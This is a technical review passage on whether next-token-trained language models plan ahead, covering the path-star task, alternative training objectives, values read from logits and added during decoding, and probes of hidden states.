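Blondel and colleagues checked the result on small transformers, with few enough possible texts to sum over all of them. One setting had 8 tokens and texts of length 4, for 4,096 possible texts, and another had 4 tokens and texts of length 8, for 65,536. The networks had either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. Each position could attend to the whole text in the energy-based models, but only to the text before it in the autoregressive models. Both kinds converged to the same minimum, and their loss curves nearly coincided throughout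 training.

The autoregressive logits also approached the ones that the soft Bellman equation gives for the trained energy-based model, except when one text had almost all the probability in the data distribution. In that case the two models' probabilities matched but their logits did not, because when a token's probability is close to 1, even a large change in its logit barely changes that probability.

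These networks trained on the exact average loss over all possible texts, so no text was missing from their training. Real models train on a tiny sample of possible texts and have to generalise to new prompts. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum and that the model can assign any logits to each prefix, which sets aside the limits on network size from the previous section. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for optimisation or approximation error.

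A model can also come very close to the minimum loss without learning any lookahead. Suppose each text has 1,000 tokens, and one of them is a choice between two options that depends on what comes later. A model that predicts everything else as well as possible but guesses at that token has a total loss only log 2, or 0.69 nats, above the minimum, which is about 0.0007 nats per token.

### The path-star task

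Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which exactly one token needs lookahead. A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length. The prompt lists all the connections, or edges, in random order, and then names the start node and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out that arm from the start. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

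4 → 8 → 2 → 7

4 → 5 → 10 → 6

4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The prompt might list the edges 5→10, 4→8, 1→3, 2→7, 4→9, 10→6, 8→2, 4→5, 9→1, with 4 as the start and 7 as the goal. The correct path is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The 4 is easy to predict because the prompt names it as the start. The next token is hard because 8, 5 and 9 all follow 4, and the edges out of 4 don't show which of them leads to 7. One way to find out is to work backward from 7, following 2→7 back to 2 and then 8→2 back to 8, which is next to the start. After the model has written 8, only one edge leaves each node on the way to 7, so there are no more choices to make.

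Under teacher forcing, the model sees the 8 when it predicts the 2, and the 2 when it predicts the 7. It can therefore get both right by finding the edge that begins with the previous node and copying its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its trainer. The lookup is easy to learn and soon brings the loss on these tokens close to zero. For the first step, the model learns only that the answer must be next to 4, so it gives 8, 5 and 9 a probability of one third each. With d arms, its chance of writing the right path is 1/d.

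In principle, the loss on the first step could still teach the model to work backward. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is hard because the model has to combine several operations correctly before the loss improves at all. With 10 candidate operations for each of 4 steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and getting three of the four operations right still yields the wrong node. They concede that the search is much shorter for a learner that happens to favour repeating one operation, which is all this task needs. In this example, such a learner would have only 10 candidates to try.

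They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Even for two arms of five nodes (including the start), there are roughly 10¹⁸ possible combinations of graph and target, so prompts practically never repeat and a network cannot solve the task by counting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest network, a pretrained GPT-2 Large.

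| Graph | Chance | Ordinary training | Reversed answers | Teacherless training | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

A smaller transformer and a Mamba network, which is not a transformer, were both trained from scratch and also stayed at or below chance. To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. Except on graphs with 20 arms, the networks followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the target. Compounding errors didn't explain the failure either, since the smaller transformer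 completed even 40-node arms with high accuracy when given the correct first step.

### Reversed and teacherless targets

In the reversed version, the model writes 7, 2, 8, 4. Each new node is the only one with an edge into the previous node, so the model never has to choose. The same lookup that undermines the forward task is enough to solve this one, and accuracy rises to nearly 100 percent. A model that wrote out the backward path as reasoning before its answer would get the same benefit.

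Bachmann and Nagarajan used teacherless training, which keeps the answer in its original order but replaces the earlier answer tokens in the input with copies of a dummy token. The network then has to predict every node from the prompt alone. It can copy the 7 from the prompt, find the 2 by going back one edge, and the 8 by going back two. In a successful run, the network's accuracy rose first on the later nodes, which suggests that it learned the path backward.

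Teacherless training worked in only 5 of the 18 combinations of network and graph. In most of the others, the network failed to fit its training data. Teacherless prediction is also unsuitable for most text, because the model chooses each token independently of the others. Suppose 73 percent of sentences end with "an accountant" and 27 percent with "a bookkeeper". A teacherless model with the right probability for each separate word would write "a accountant" 20 percent of the time. This problem doesn't arise on path-star graphs, because there is only one right answer.

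The networks in the last column of the table trained only on the first step, with no later tokens, and still failed. So the shortcut does its harm by leaving the network with only the first step to learn from, which is too little, and not by actively preventing it from learning that step. The same difficulty could therefore arise whenever training supplies only the result of a hidden multi-step calculation, even if it reveals no part of the answer.

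Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. In their example, a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent. A writer needs to know the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model trained with teacher forcing is given the betrayal and can predict the explanation from it. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. They also don't formally prove their overall argument, and they tested no network larger than GPT-2 Large.

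### Was the training signal too weak?

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with smaller networks, two million training examples and 11 runs per setting. Ordinary teacher forcing failed in every run, and training on reversed answers succeeded in every run. When the prompt instead kept each arm's edges together in order and put the question before the graph, ordinary teacher forcing succeeded in every run on graphs with two to five arms. But this version has an easy solution, because the correct first node always appears a fixed distance before the target.

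With shuffled edges, one problem was overfitting. Because the same graph almost never appeared with two different targets, a network could link the answer to accidental features of the graph. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other targets, which should teach the network to use the target. An encoder-decoder model, in which each prompt token can attend to the tokens before and after it, then learned the task by teacher forcing in 3 of 11 runs with three arms, and in 5 of 11 with more of these extra copies.

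The ordinary autoregressive transformer never succeeded on shuffled edges in these experiments. With three or more arms and one extra copy of each graph, a small version avoided overfitting in every run but still didn't learn the task. Blondel and colleagues cite this paper for the view that planning failures come from overfitting under weak supervision, but its results are more mixed, since the small network failed even without overfitting. Frydenlund also proved that an autoregressive transformer can represent a solution, so the failure does not mean that the architecture lacks the capacity.

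In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) later got ordinary autoregressive transformers to learn the task with shuffled edges by hiding some of the earlier answer tokens or replacing them with random nodes. The networks trained on 100 million freshly generated examples, but standard training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

In the three-arm example, suppose the 8 is hidden when the network has to predict the 2. The network can no longer look for the edge that begins with 8, but it can find the edge that ends in 7, which is the first part of the backward search it needs to predict the 8. Frydenlund argues that networks learn this search when training includes smaller versions of it, and that standard path-star training includes none because every later token has an easier solution. On this account, training doesn't have to prevent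 the shortcut as long as the smaller versions come from somewhere else.

This refutes the strong claim that autoregressive transformers can't learn the task from next-token targets. It also supports much of Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis, because hiding answer tokens works by removing some of what teacher forcing reveals. The success is limited to small graphs. The networks learned less reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous, and Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues found the same pattern in graph search.

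Ordinary text probably contains more of the smaller lookahead problems than path-star graphs do. Choosing "a" or "an" requires looking ahead one or two words, and writing a rhyme requires looking ahead a line. If Frydenlund is right, practice on short cases could help a model learn longer ones, but the path-star experiments don't test this.

### Long sequences and imitation

Blondel and colleagues also cite a more general defence of training on recorded behaviour. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, and teacher forcing is the text version of it, with the human writer as the expert. A long-standing worry is that a small mistake takes the learner into situations that the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes. On the usual analysis, the reward lost in this way can be as large as

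R × T × log|Π| / n

up to a constant factor. Here R is the largest possible total reward, T is the number of steps, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the factor T disappears if the learner minimises the log loss, as language models do. This holds when the expert's actions are deterministic and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. With R = 1, log|Π| = 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, the old formula limits the loss to 10 for 1,000 steps, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The new formula limits it to 0.01 for any number of steps. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss didn't grow with the length of the task. In language generation it was also largely independent of length, though those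 results were less clear-cut.

This answers the worry about compounding errors well, but the path-star networks fail at the first step. The theorem assumes that the set of policies includes the expert's and that the learner finds the policy that best fits the demonstrations. It also needs more demonstrations when the set is larger. The small transformer that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained has about 21 million weights in its layers. If each weight takes 16 bits, log|Π| is about 235 million, so with 200,000 examples the formula bounds the loss at over 1,000, when the maximum possible loss is 1. A subtler measure of the network's complexity might give a smaller bound, but this version of the theorem doesn't rule out the failure.

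### Objective or optimisation

Blondel and colleagues reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan that optimisation or approximation error makes the minimum of the next-token objective hard to reach, and that the objective itself is not at fault. On path-star graphs, a model that reaches the minimum always gets the first step right. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't dispute this, since their complaint is about what networks learn.

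Approximation error is an unlikely explanation. GPT-2 Large learned to predict the first step from the prompt on most of the small graphs under teacherless training, so a network of that size can represent the solution. In the original experiments, the networks fit their training graphs, in most cases with 100 percent accuracy, but failed on new ones. This is a failure to generalise from limited data, which Blondel and colleagues' explanation leaves out. In Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, the standard networks trained on a steady supply of new graphs and never found the solution, so the problem there was optimisation.

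But whether a model learns to look ahead also depends on how hard the objective is to optimise. Ordinary, reversed and teacherless training all have their minimum at the correct path, since each prompt has only one. The same GPT-2 Large reached it nearly every time with reversed answers, on some graphs with teacherless training, and never with ordinary training. Objectives with the same minimum can therefore produce different models. The shared minimum shows that next-token training doesn't reward short-sightedness, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to look ahead.

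### Training methods that add lookahead

Several training methods are designed to make networks anticipate more than the next token. When one of them improves results, the network may have learned to look ahead, or it may only have benefited from extra computation. Results from the 2023 lookahead attention model, which conditioned each prediction on sampled continuations, did not distinguish between these explanations on some tasks.

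Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict several of the following tokens at each position. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's version, in which extra modules predict the later tokens during training and are then discarded. The finished model does no more computation per token than an ordinary one, so any improvement has to come from what it learned.

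On path-star graphs, a simple form of this works fairly well. Frydenlund reports that Yin and colleagues (2024) solved the task in most cases by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to predict the nodes of the correct arm as an unordered set. Frydenlund got better results by training the network to rank the nodes. Before the first step in the three-arm example, the network should score 8 above 2, 2 above 7, and all three above the nodes on other arms. The 7 and the 2 are easier to find than the 8, so the extra targets again include smaller parts of the search.

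*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) alters the training text and leaves the network and the loss almost unchanged. The method copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and puts it between two special markers. For the three-arm example, the altered answer could be 4, [2], 8, 2, 7. Predicting the inserted 2 takes one step back from 7, and predicting the 8 then takes one step back from 2. The network trains on a mixture of altered and unaltered examples.

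With two, five or twenty arms of five nodes, this raised accuracy to 100 percent, from 50, 20 and 5 percent respectively. The networks wrote no inserted text at test time, so the gain came from training, not from extra tokens. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed close to 50 percent under the same conditions, but it rose to 91 percent when the network first wrote its own piece of the later path. The extra tokens may have helped in themselves, but they also contained part of the answer, which splits one long search into two shorter ones.

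Thankaraj and colleagues also tested the method on a standard graph problem, finding groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. The network had to write out each step of a known algorithm before giving its answer. On the largest problems, the inserted text raised accuracy from 27 to 48 percent, again without extra tokens at test time. This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond a task designed to make ordinary training fail.

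The latent lookahead method of Noci and colleagues adds computation when the model runs. At chosen positions, the network feeds its hidden state back in as input several times before it writes the next token. Training matches each of these extra states to a token further ahead, so the third state is trained to predict the third token from that point. The states can all attend to one another, so the network can revise its next token in light of the later ones. In a 4×4 Sudoku, for example, the first blank might allow a 1 or a 3. If a later blank in the same row can only be a 3, the first has to be a 1.

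To control for extra computation, Noci and colleagues trained another network with the same number of additional "pause" tokens, which give it more computation but no future tokens to predict. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. ProsQA is a set of logic questions.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
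| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens account for about half of the improvement on 4×4 Sudoku. On 9×9 Sudoku they make no difference, while latent lookahead nearly triples the score, so additional tokens alone don't explain the gains.

The comparison still doesn't fully match the two networks' computation. A network can process all its pause tokens in a single pass through its layers, but latent lookahead needs a new pass for each extra state, because each state depends on the one before it. Latent lookahead can therefore carry out longer chains of dependent steps, like those in the problem of tracking swapped cups, and some of the improvement may come from this. Separating this effect from the effect of predicting future tokens requires a network that makes the same repeated passes but has no future tokens to predict.

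## Reading values out of language models, and adding them

Training a language model on rewards that arrive only at the end of a sequence changes the probabilities of early tokens according to those rewards. After this training, the soft value of a prefix, measured relative to the reference model, represents future reward in a fairly concrete sense. Researchers have tried both to read these values out of trained networks and to supply them from outside.

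### How reward training changes an early token

Suppose the reference model's next token is either X or Y, each with probability 0.5. At some task, 20 percent of its continuations after X succeed, and 60 percent of those after Y. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.5.

Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives every whole text a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β). A success therefore gets a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and a failure gets a weight of 1. The average weights after the two tokens are

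X: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 2.28

Y: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.83

The reference model gives X and Y a probability of 0.5 each, so the new probability of Y is 4.83/(2.28 + 4.83), or 0.68. Y becomes more likely even though writing it brings no immediate reward. The soft values are β times the logarithms of the weights, which gives 0.41 after X and 0.79 after Y.

The best policy changes later tokens too. Under it, the chance of success is 0.65 after X and 0.92 after Y, and the overall chance rises from 0.40 to 0.83. Changing only the first token would have raised the overall chance to just 0.47.

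Sampling directly from the best policy is intractable, so engineers train an autoregressive model to approximate it. A model's score is its reward minus its KL penalty, and it falls short of the best possible score by β times the model's KL divergence from the best policy. In the example, the best score is 0.634, and the untrained reference model scores 0.40.

This KL divergence is an average over texts that the model writes, so during training the model learns about good endings only from those it happens to reach. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about 90 percent of 100-attempt batches contain no success.

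Even when the model produces a successful answer, the reward may take many updates to affect the first token. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) consider training each logit to match the soft value at the next position. If the logits are stored in a table, the first update changes only the last token's logit, the second changes the last two, and so on, so a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 updates to reach the first token. They expect neural networks to behave similarly, and their method speeds this up with a multi-step version of the equation.

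### Values in preference-trained models

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* gives a token-by-token derivation of direct preference optimization, the training method based on pairs of better and worse answers. For an optimal policy, the soft Bellman equation with a reference model gives

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s,a) + V(sa) − V(s)

Adding this up over an answer cancels all the soft values except the prompt's. The total reward is therefore V(prompt) plus β times the sum of the log-ratios. Two answers to one prompt share V(prompt), so it drops out when they are compared, and training needs only the log-ratios.

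Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix also doesn't change these ratios. In the example, β times the log-ratio is −0.22 for X and 0.15 for Y, and the difference of 0.38 equals the difference between their soft values. But a log-ratio combines a token's own reward with the change in soft value that the token causes, and comparisons between whole answers can't separate the two.

To see whether such ratios identify individual mistakes, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens, although the training data compared only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but it's a qualitative result from a few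 examples.

The sign of a log-ratio is easy to misread because its expected value under the reference model is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive. In the example, the average of −0.22 and 0.15 is slightly negative for this reason. *From r to Q\** uses this to explain why the probabilities of preferred answers often fall during preference training. Engineers commonly train the reference model on those same answers, so any movement away from it lowers their average log probability.

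The same algebra applies to beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step, extends them all, and retains the most probable. Under an optimal reward-trained policy, the log probability of a partial text includes the soft value of what follows, so ranking by probability amounts to ranking by reward so far (including the reference model's log probabilities) plus future value. GPT-4 compared the Pythia model's summaries with the human-preferred ones on 256 test prompts, and the model's summaries won 10 to 15 percent more often with five beams than without search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which the researchers took as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

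Such errors may depend partly on the wording of the training answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the reward implied by a model's probabilities for another. The change depends partly on a coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from each answer, which is the product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. It is close to 1 if the tokens are the same and the model expected neither. If the tokens differ, it is usually near zero or negative. What the model learns from one answer may therefore carry over less to an answer with the same meaning in different words than to one that merely uses the same words.

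### A reward from any model's logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a good general-purpose reward. They treat the model's logits as soft Q-values and subtract the next soft value, which is how the equivalence maps logits to rewards. They call the result the "endogenous reward".

The rewards of single tokens depend on the arbitrary constants in the logits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and they don't claim to recover the true one. Their theory concerns comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The endogenous reward of a whole answer is its log probability plus the prompt's soft value (at β = 1). Both answers share that soft value, so the constants cancel, and the answer with the higher reward is the one the model was more likely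 to write.

They tested this on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, they compared their reward with reward models trained on human preferences and with asking the same Qwen model whether an answer is correct.

| Percentage of pairs ranked correctly | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
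| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Asking the model (generative verifier) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches the best trained model on average, but most of its advantage comes from chat. On math and code, where a good answer depends on whether the steps work, it does little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Likelihood seems more useful for judging whether a reply looks helpful than whether a program runs.

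The reward does respond to instructions. With a system prompt that asked for academic answers, the model picked the preferred answer 76.9 percent of the time on academic questions and 52.6 percent on entertainment questions. With a prompt about entertainment, the figures were 30.4 and 72.1 percent. One would expect this of a likelihood, since the prompt changes which answers are probable.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. Their theory compares upper limits on how much worse a model does than the people it imitates. The limit grows with the square of the answer's length after ordinary next-token training, but only in proportion to length after reward training. A smaller upper limit doesn't establish that the reward-trained model is better.

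A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the training makes the model commit to what it already favoured. If the reward is log probability, a policy that maximises it writes the most probable answer every time. With Li and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.01, the theoretical best policy is the original model with every answer's probability raised to the 101st power and rescaled. Committing this way can help a lot when a model tends to wander, and in the example they print, the original model drifted into nonsense and stray Python code. But in the bat-and-ball puzzle, where the text-trained model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, the same procedure would make it give that answer almost every time. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false statements that fit its learned patterns, and they describe their experiments as initial.

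So none of these results requires the log-sum-exp at an intermediate prefix to measure how well the text will turn out, because the soft values cancel before the answers are compared.

### The raw log-sum-exp

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* uses the log-sum-exp at individual positions. Its "energy" is minus the log-sum-exp, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty about the next token. This energy has a correlation of 0.54 with the spread of Sokoban rewards, so the log-sum-exp has a correlation of −0.54. Prompts on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed therefore tended to have lower log-sum-exps at the moves.

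The energy, which is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, reflects uncertainty only to the extent that training happened to leave the logits on a comparable scale from one prefix to the next. Two tokens with logits of 5 and 5 are equally likely, and their energy is −5.7. Two tokens with logits of 1 and −3 have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, yet their energy is higher, at −1.0.

The paper subtracts the average energy of all the move tokens in a training batch, which removes a constant they all share but not the free constant at each prefix, which can vary. It argues that the absolute scale of the logits is useful information, and tests this on a simulated shopping task by giving more weight in training to tokens with high energy. The resulting model bought the right product in 36.7 percent of cases, compared with 30.9 percent for weighting by entropy, which the constants can't affect.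 Each figure comes from 256 attempts, so the difference is about 15 purchases and could well be chance. The Sokoban correlation is much less likely to be noise, but it covers only one model on one game.

ShiQ addresses the constants because they interfere with training. Suppose an engineer treats the reference model's logits as initial soft Q-values and adds its log probabilities as a local reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, the reference model is already the best policy, so training should change nothing. But if the log-sum-exp is 2 at one prefix and 5 at the next, the soft Bellman equation is off by 3β at that step. Training would then alter the network just to correct its constants, and might damage its probabilities in the process.

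Clavier and colleagues rewrite the equation in terms of differences from the reference model. With ℓ for the new logits and v for their log-sum-exp,

β[ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a)] = r(s,a) + β[v(sa) − v_ref(sa)]

where the last term is absent if a ends the text. With zero reward, the reference logits now satisfy the equation exactly, whatever constants they contain.

The rewritten equation has only one solution, so it also determines the constants. In a network that satisfied it everywhere, β times the increase in the log-sum-exp at a prefix would equal the soft value measured from the reference model. In the two-token example, this value would be 0.41 after X and 0.79 after Y. We could read the future reward from the log-sum-exp because the training loss penalises any other value. The same is not true of a network trained only on text, because its loss does not depend on the constants.

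It also doesn't carry over to every method that treats logits as Q-values. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single Bellman equation for each whole text. Adding the token equations over a text cancels the soft values at every prefix after the prompt, so such a loss can train the probabilities without determining those values.

### Predicting success from hidden states

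Another approach is to train a probe instead of using the logits. One samples many completions of a prefix from the model, records how often they succeed, and trains the probe to predict that frequency from the model's hidden state at the prefix. The logits' constants no longer matter, because the probe's target is measured.

This target is the average reward under the current policy, which differs from the soft value. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the average is the success rate and determines the soft value, as in the calculation for X and Y, but with other rewards the average isn't enough. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have an average of 0.5, but at β = 0.1 their soft values are 0.5 and 0.93, because a policy can learn to favour the half of the second prefix's continuations that earns 1.

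Engineers already train predictors of this kind for reinforcement learning. In proximal policy optimization, a standard method, a learned value function estimates the reward still to come from each prefix. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* trained such a function alongside the policy in its comparison runs, matching its estimates to the rewards that followed. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization, drops the value function and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

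According to *Q-SFT* (2024), learning values differs so much from next-token prediction that it usually requires new output layers (value heads) with newly initialized weights. Value heads would be less necessary if pretrained logits already contained usable values for a new task.

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) uses predicted rewards to choose which model should answer a prompt. This only requires predicting which model will probably do best, which is possible without showing how any of them works. The same caution applies to a probe that predicts success before a model has written anything. It may have learned that long sums are harder than short ones, which is a fact about the prompt rather than about a particular continuation. A stricter test would compare prefixes of different answers to the same prompt, including some that have already gone wrong,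 so that the difficulty of the question stays the same.

Even a good prediction may not affect what the network does. In the chess study by Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's estimate of its winning chances nearly always favoured the correct move, even in the puzzles it failed. A probe for success can show that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the network uses it.

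### Adding a value during generation

A separate predictor's value estimates can also steer a model without retraining it. At each step, the decoding algorithm multiplies each candidate token's probability by a weight based on the predicted value of what would follow, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Yang and Klein (2021) used a future discriminator, a classifier that estimates from an unfinished text the probability that the finished text will have a desired property. By Bayes' rule, a token's probability given that the finished text has the property is proportional to the token's original probability times the chance of getting the property after that token. For X and Y, these products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so Y gets a probability of 0.75. If the classifier were exact and the program applied it at every token, every finished text would have the property,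 and the relative probabilities of those texts would be the same as in the original model.

Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding trains a value function to predict the expected reward of the model's own continuations. One version multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of this value divided by β. Another draws several candidate pieces of text and keeps the one with the highest value. If it drew four single-token candidates, it would choose Y unless all four were X, so the probability of choosing Y would be 0.94.

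Using average rewards instead of soft values makes little difference when β is large but a big difference when β is small. The table gives the probability of Y under each.

| β | With soft values | With average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

The average-reward column is correct if the reference model will write everything after this token, because a text that begins with X then has an 80 percent chance of failing. If the program will also steer the later tokens, it can still prevent that failure, so the soft-value column is correct. There is then less reason to avoid X, and the probability of Y never exceeds 0.75. A program that uses average rewards at every step therefore steers early tokens more strongly than is optimal under the KL-penalised objective.

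Blondel and colleagues mention twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which comes from Zhao and colleagues (2024), as a tool for this kind of problem. The method generates many texts in parallel. After each step, it weights every unfinished text by a twist, a learned estimate of how well the text will turn out, and then resamples, so that promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear. With 1,000 texts, half beginning with X and half with Y, weights of 2.28 and 4.83 would leave about 320 that begin with X and 680 with Y. The final weights use the true reward, which corrects errors in the twists if there are enough texts. With only a few texts, a bad twist can eliminate the ones that would have succeeded.

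Engineers can also borrow a value from another language model. In proxy tuning, they train a small model on rewards or preferences and divide its new probabilities by its old ones. They then multiply a larger model's probabilities by these ratios and rescale the results to sum to 1. They can raise the ratios to a power to adjust the strength of the effect. Suppose the larger model gives Y a probability of 0.4, and training raised the small model's from 0.5 to 0.68. With a power of 1, the larger model's probability of Y becomes 0.59. *From r to Q\** shows that this ratio plays the same role as the output of an explicitly trained value function, since its logarithm is the small model's Q-value minus its soft value, all divided by β. TreeBoN's scores for unfinished answers are based on the same ratios.

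### What a gain from an added value implies

The probabilities of a model trained only on text reflect which endings are likely, not which ones earn a particular reward. They therefore don't fully account for that future reward, so it is unsurprising if an added value improves the model's results.

The inference needs more care for a reward-trained model, because steering can raise the reward of even an optimal policy. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives Y a probability of 0.68 and succeeds 83 percent of the time. A second round of steering, using soft values measured from this policy, raises the probability of Y to 0.74 and the success rate to 97 percent. The first policy had already taken full account of the future, so the second earns more reward only by departing further from the reference model. Once we subtract the original KL penalty, the second policy scores 0.58, compared with 0.63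 for the first.

A fair comparison therefore holds the KL divergence from the reference model fixed. The optimal policy earns the most reward possible at its divergence, so if steering raises the reward without raising the divergence, the unsteered model's probabilities didn't fully account for future reward. Win rates alone can't show this. Five-beam search in *From r to Q\** produced gains comparable to those Mudgal and colleagues reported for value-guided search, even though it used only the preference-trained model's own probabilities, without an added value function.

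A value head can improve the output even if the network already had the relevant information. A head that reads a frozen model's hidden states works only with what those states contain and what it learned from examples of success and failure. If it improves the output, the hidden states may already have represented much about where the text was going, without the logits using it for this goal.

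## What hidden states reveal about later tokens

Hidden states can carry information about words that a model has not yet written and about whether its answer will succeed. Researchers test for this by trying to predict what the model goes on to write from its hidden states at one position. These predictions are often much more accurate than chance, but this can also be true for a network that does no planning.

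### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In their example, the model should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The network computes its next-token logits from the hidden state at "in", so that state has to lead to "New". The experiment tests whether the same state also contains information about "York".

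One method trains a linear map to predict the later token from the hidden state. Another transplants the hidden state into an unrelated text. It runs GPT-J on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaces the hidden state of the last token with that of "in" from the original text, and lets the model continue. If the model writes "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted state. The most successful version replaces the generic prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

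With the trained vectors, the transplant predicted GPT-J's second token ("York" in the example) with just over 48 percent accuracy, compared with about 25 percent for the linear map and 20.1 percent for a table of bigram counts. The transplant worked best with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read from the last layer. Names such as "New York" were no easier to predict than other text.

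These figures are higher than a plain forecast would give, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and because the transplanted run also receives the intervening tokens. For example, it already has "New" when it predicts "York". Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26 percent when confidence was below 30 percent to 95 percent when it was above 90 percent. The method therefore works best on text that is easy to predict.

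To write the 6, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 must have a hidden state that leads to 6. A probe could learn to output 12, the number three steps later, whenever it receives this state. But the probe would have done the addition, and the network may not have represented 12 at all. Hanna and Ameisen add that a network may contain the information a probe finds without using it.

### Features for now and features for later

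A hidden state can also contain information about later tokens for different reasons. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) try to separate two of them in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Under their "pre-caching" hypothesis, the network computes features for use at a later position, even though they don't help with the current prediction. Under their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the network computes only features that help it predict the next token, and those same features turn out to be useful later.

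Next-token training can produce pre-caching because each position in a transformer reads the hidden states of earlier positions. When the network predicts a later token badly, training also changes how it computes those earlier states. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect with "myopic training", in which the network still reads earlier hidden states but the loss on a token can't change how the network computes them. Each position therefore learns to compute only what helps its own prediction. The "myopia gap", the difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

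They first tried a task that rewards preparation. Each position n receives a random number xₙ. With probability p, the network has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

and otherwise it only has to repeat xₙ. A network with two layers can do this by computing the sine of each number when it arrives and adding up ten stored sines when it needs them. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, so computing it straight away is purely preparation.

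With p = 0.3, the ordinary network had a scaled loss of 0.003. The myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. At p = 0.01, the network never needs about 90 percent of the sines, but ordinary training still reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training. A linear probe recovered the sine of each number from the ordinary network's first layer. This result does not have the problem that the counting example had, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship, so the probe could not have calculated the sine itself.

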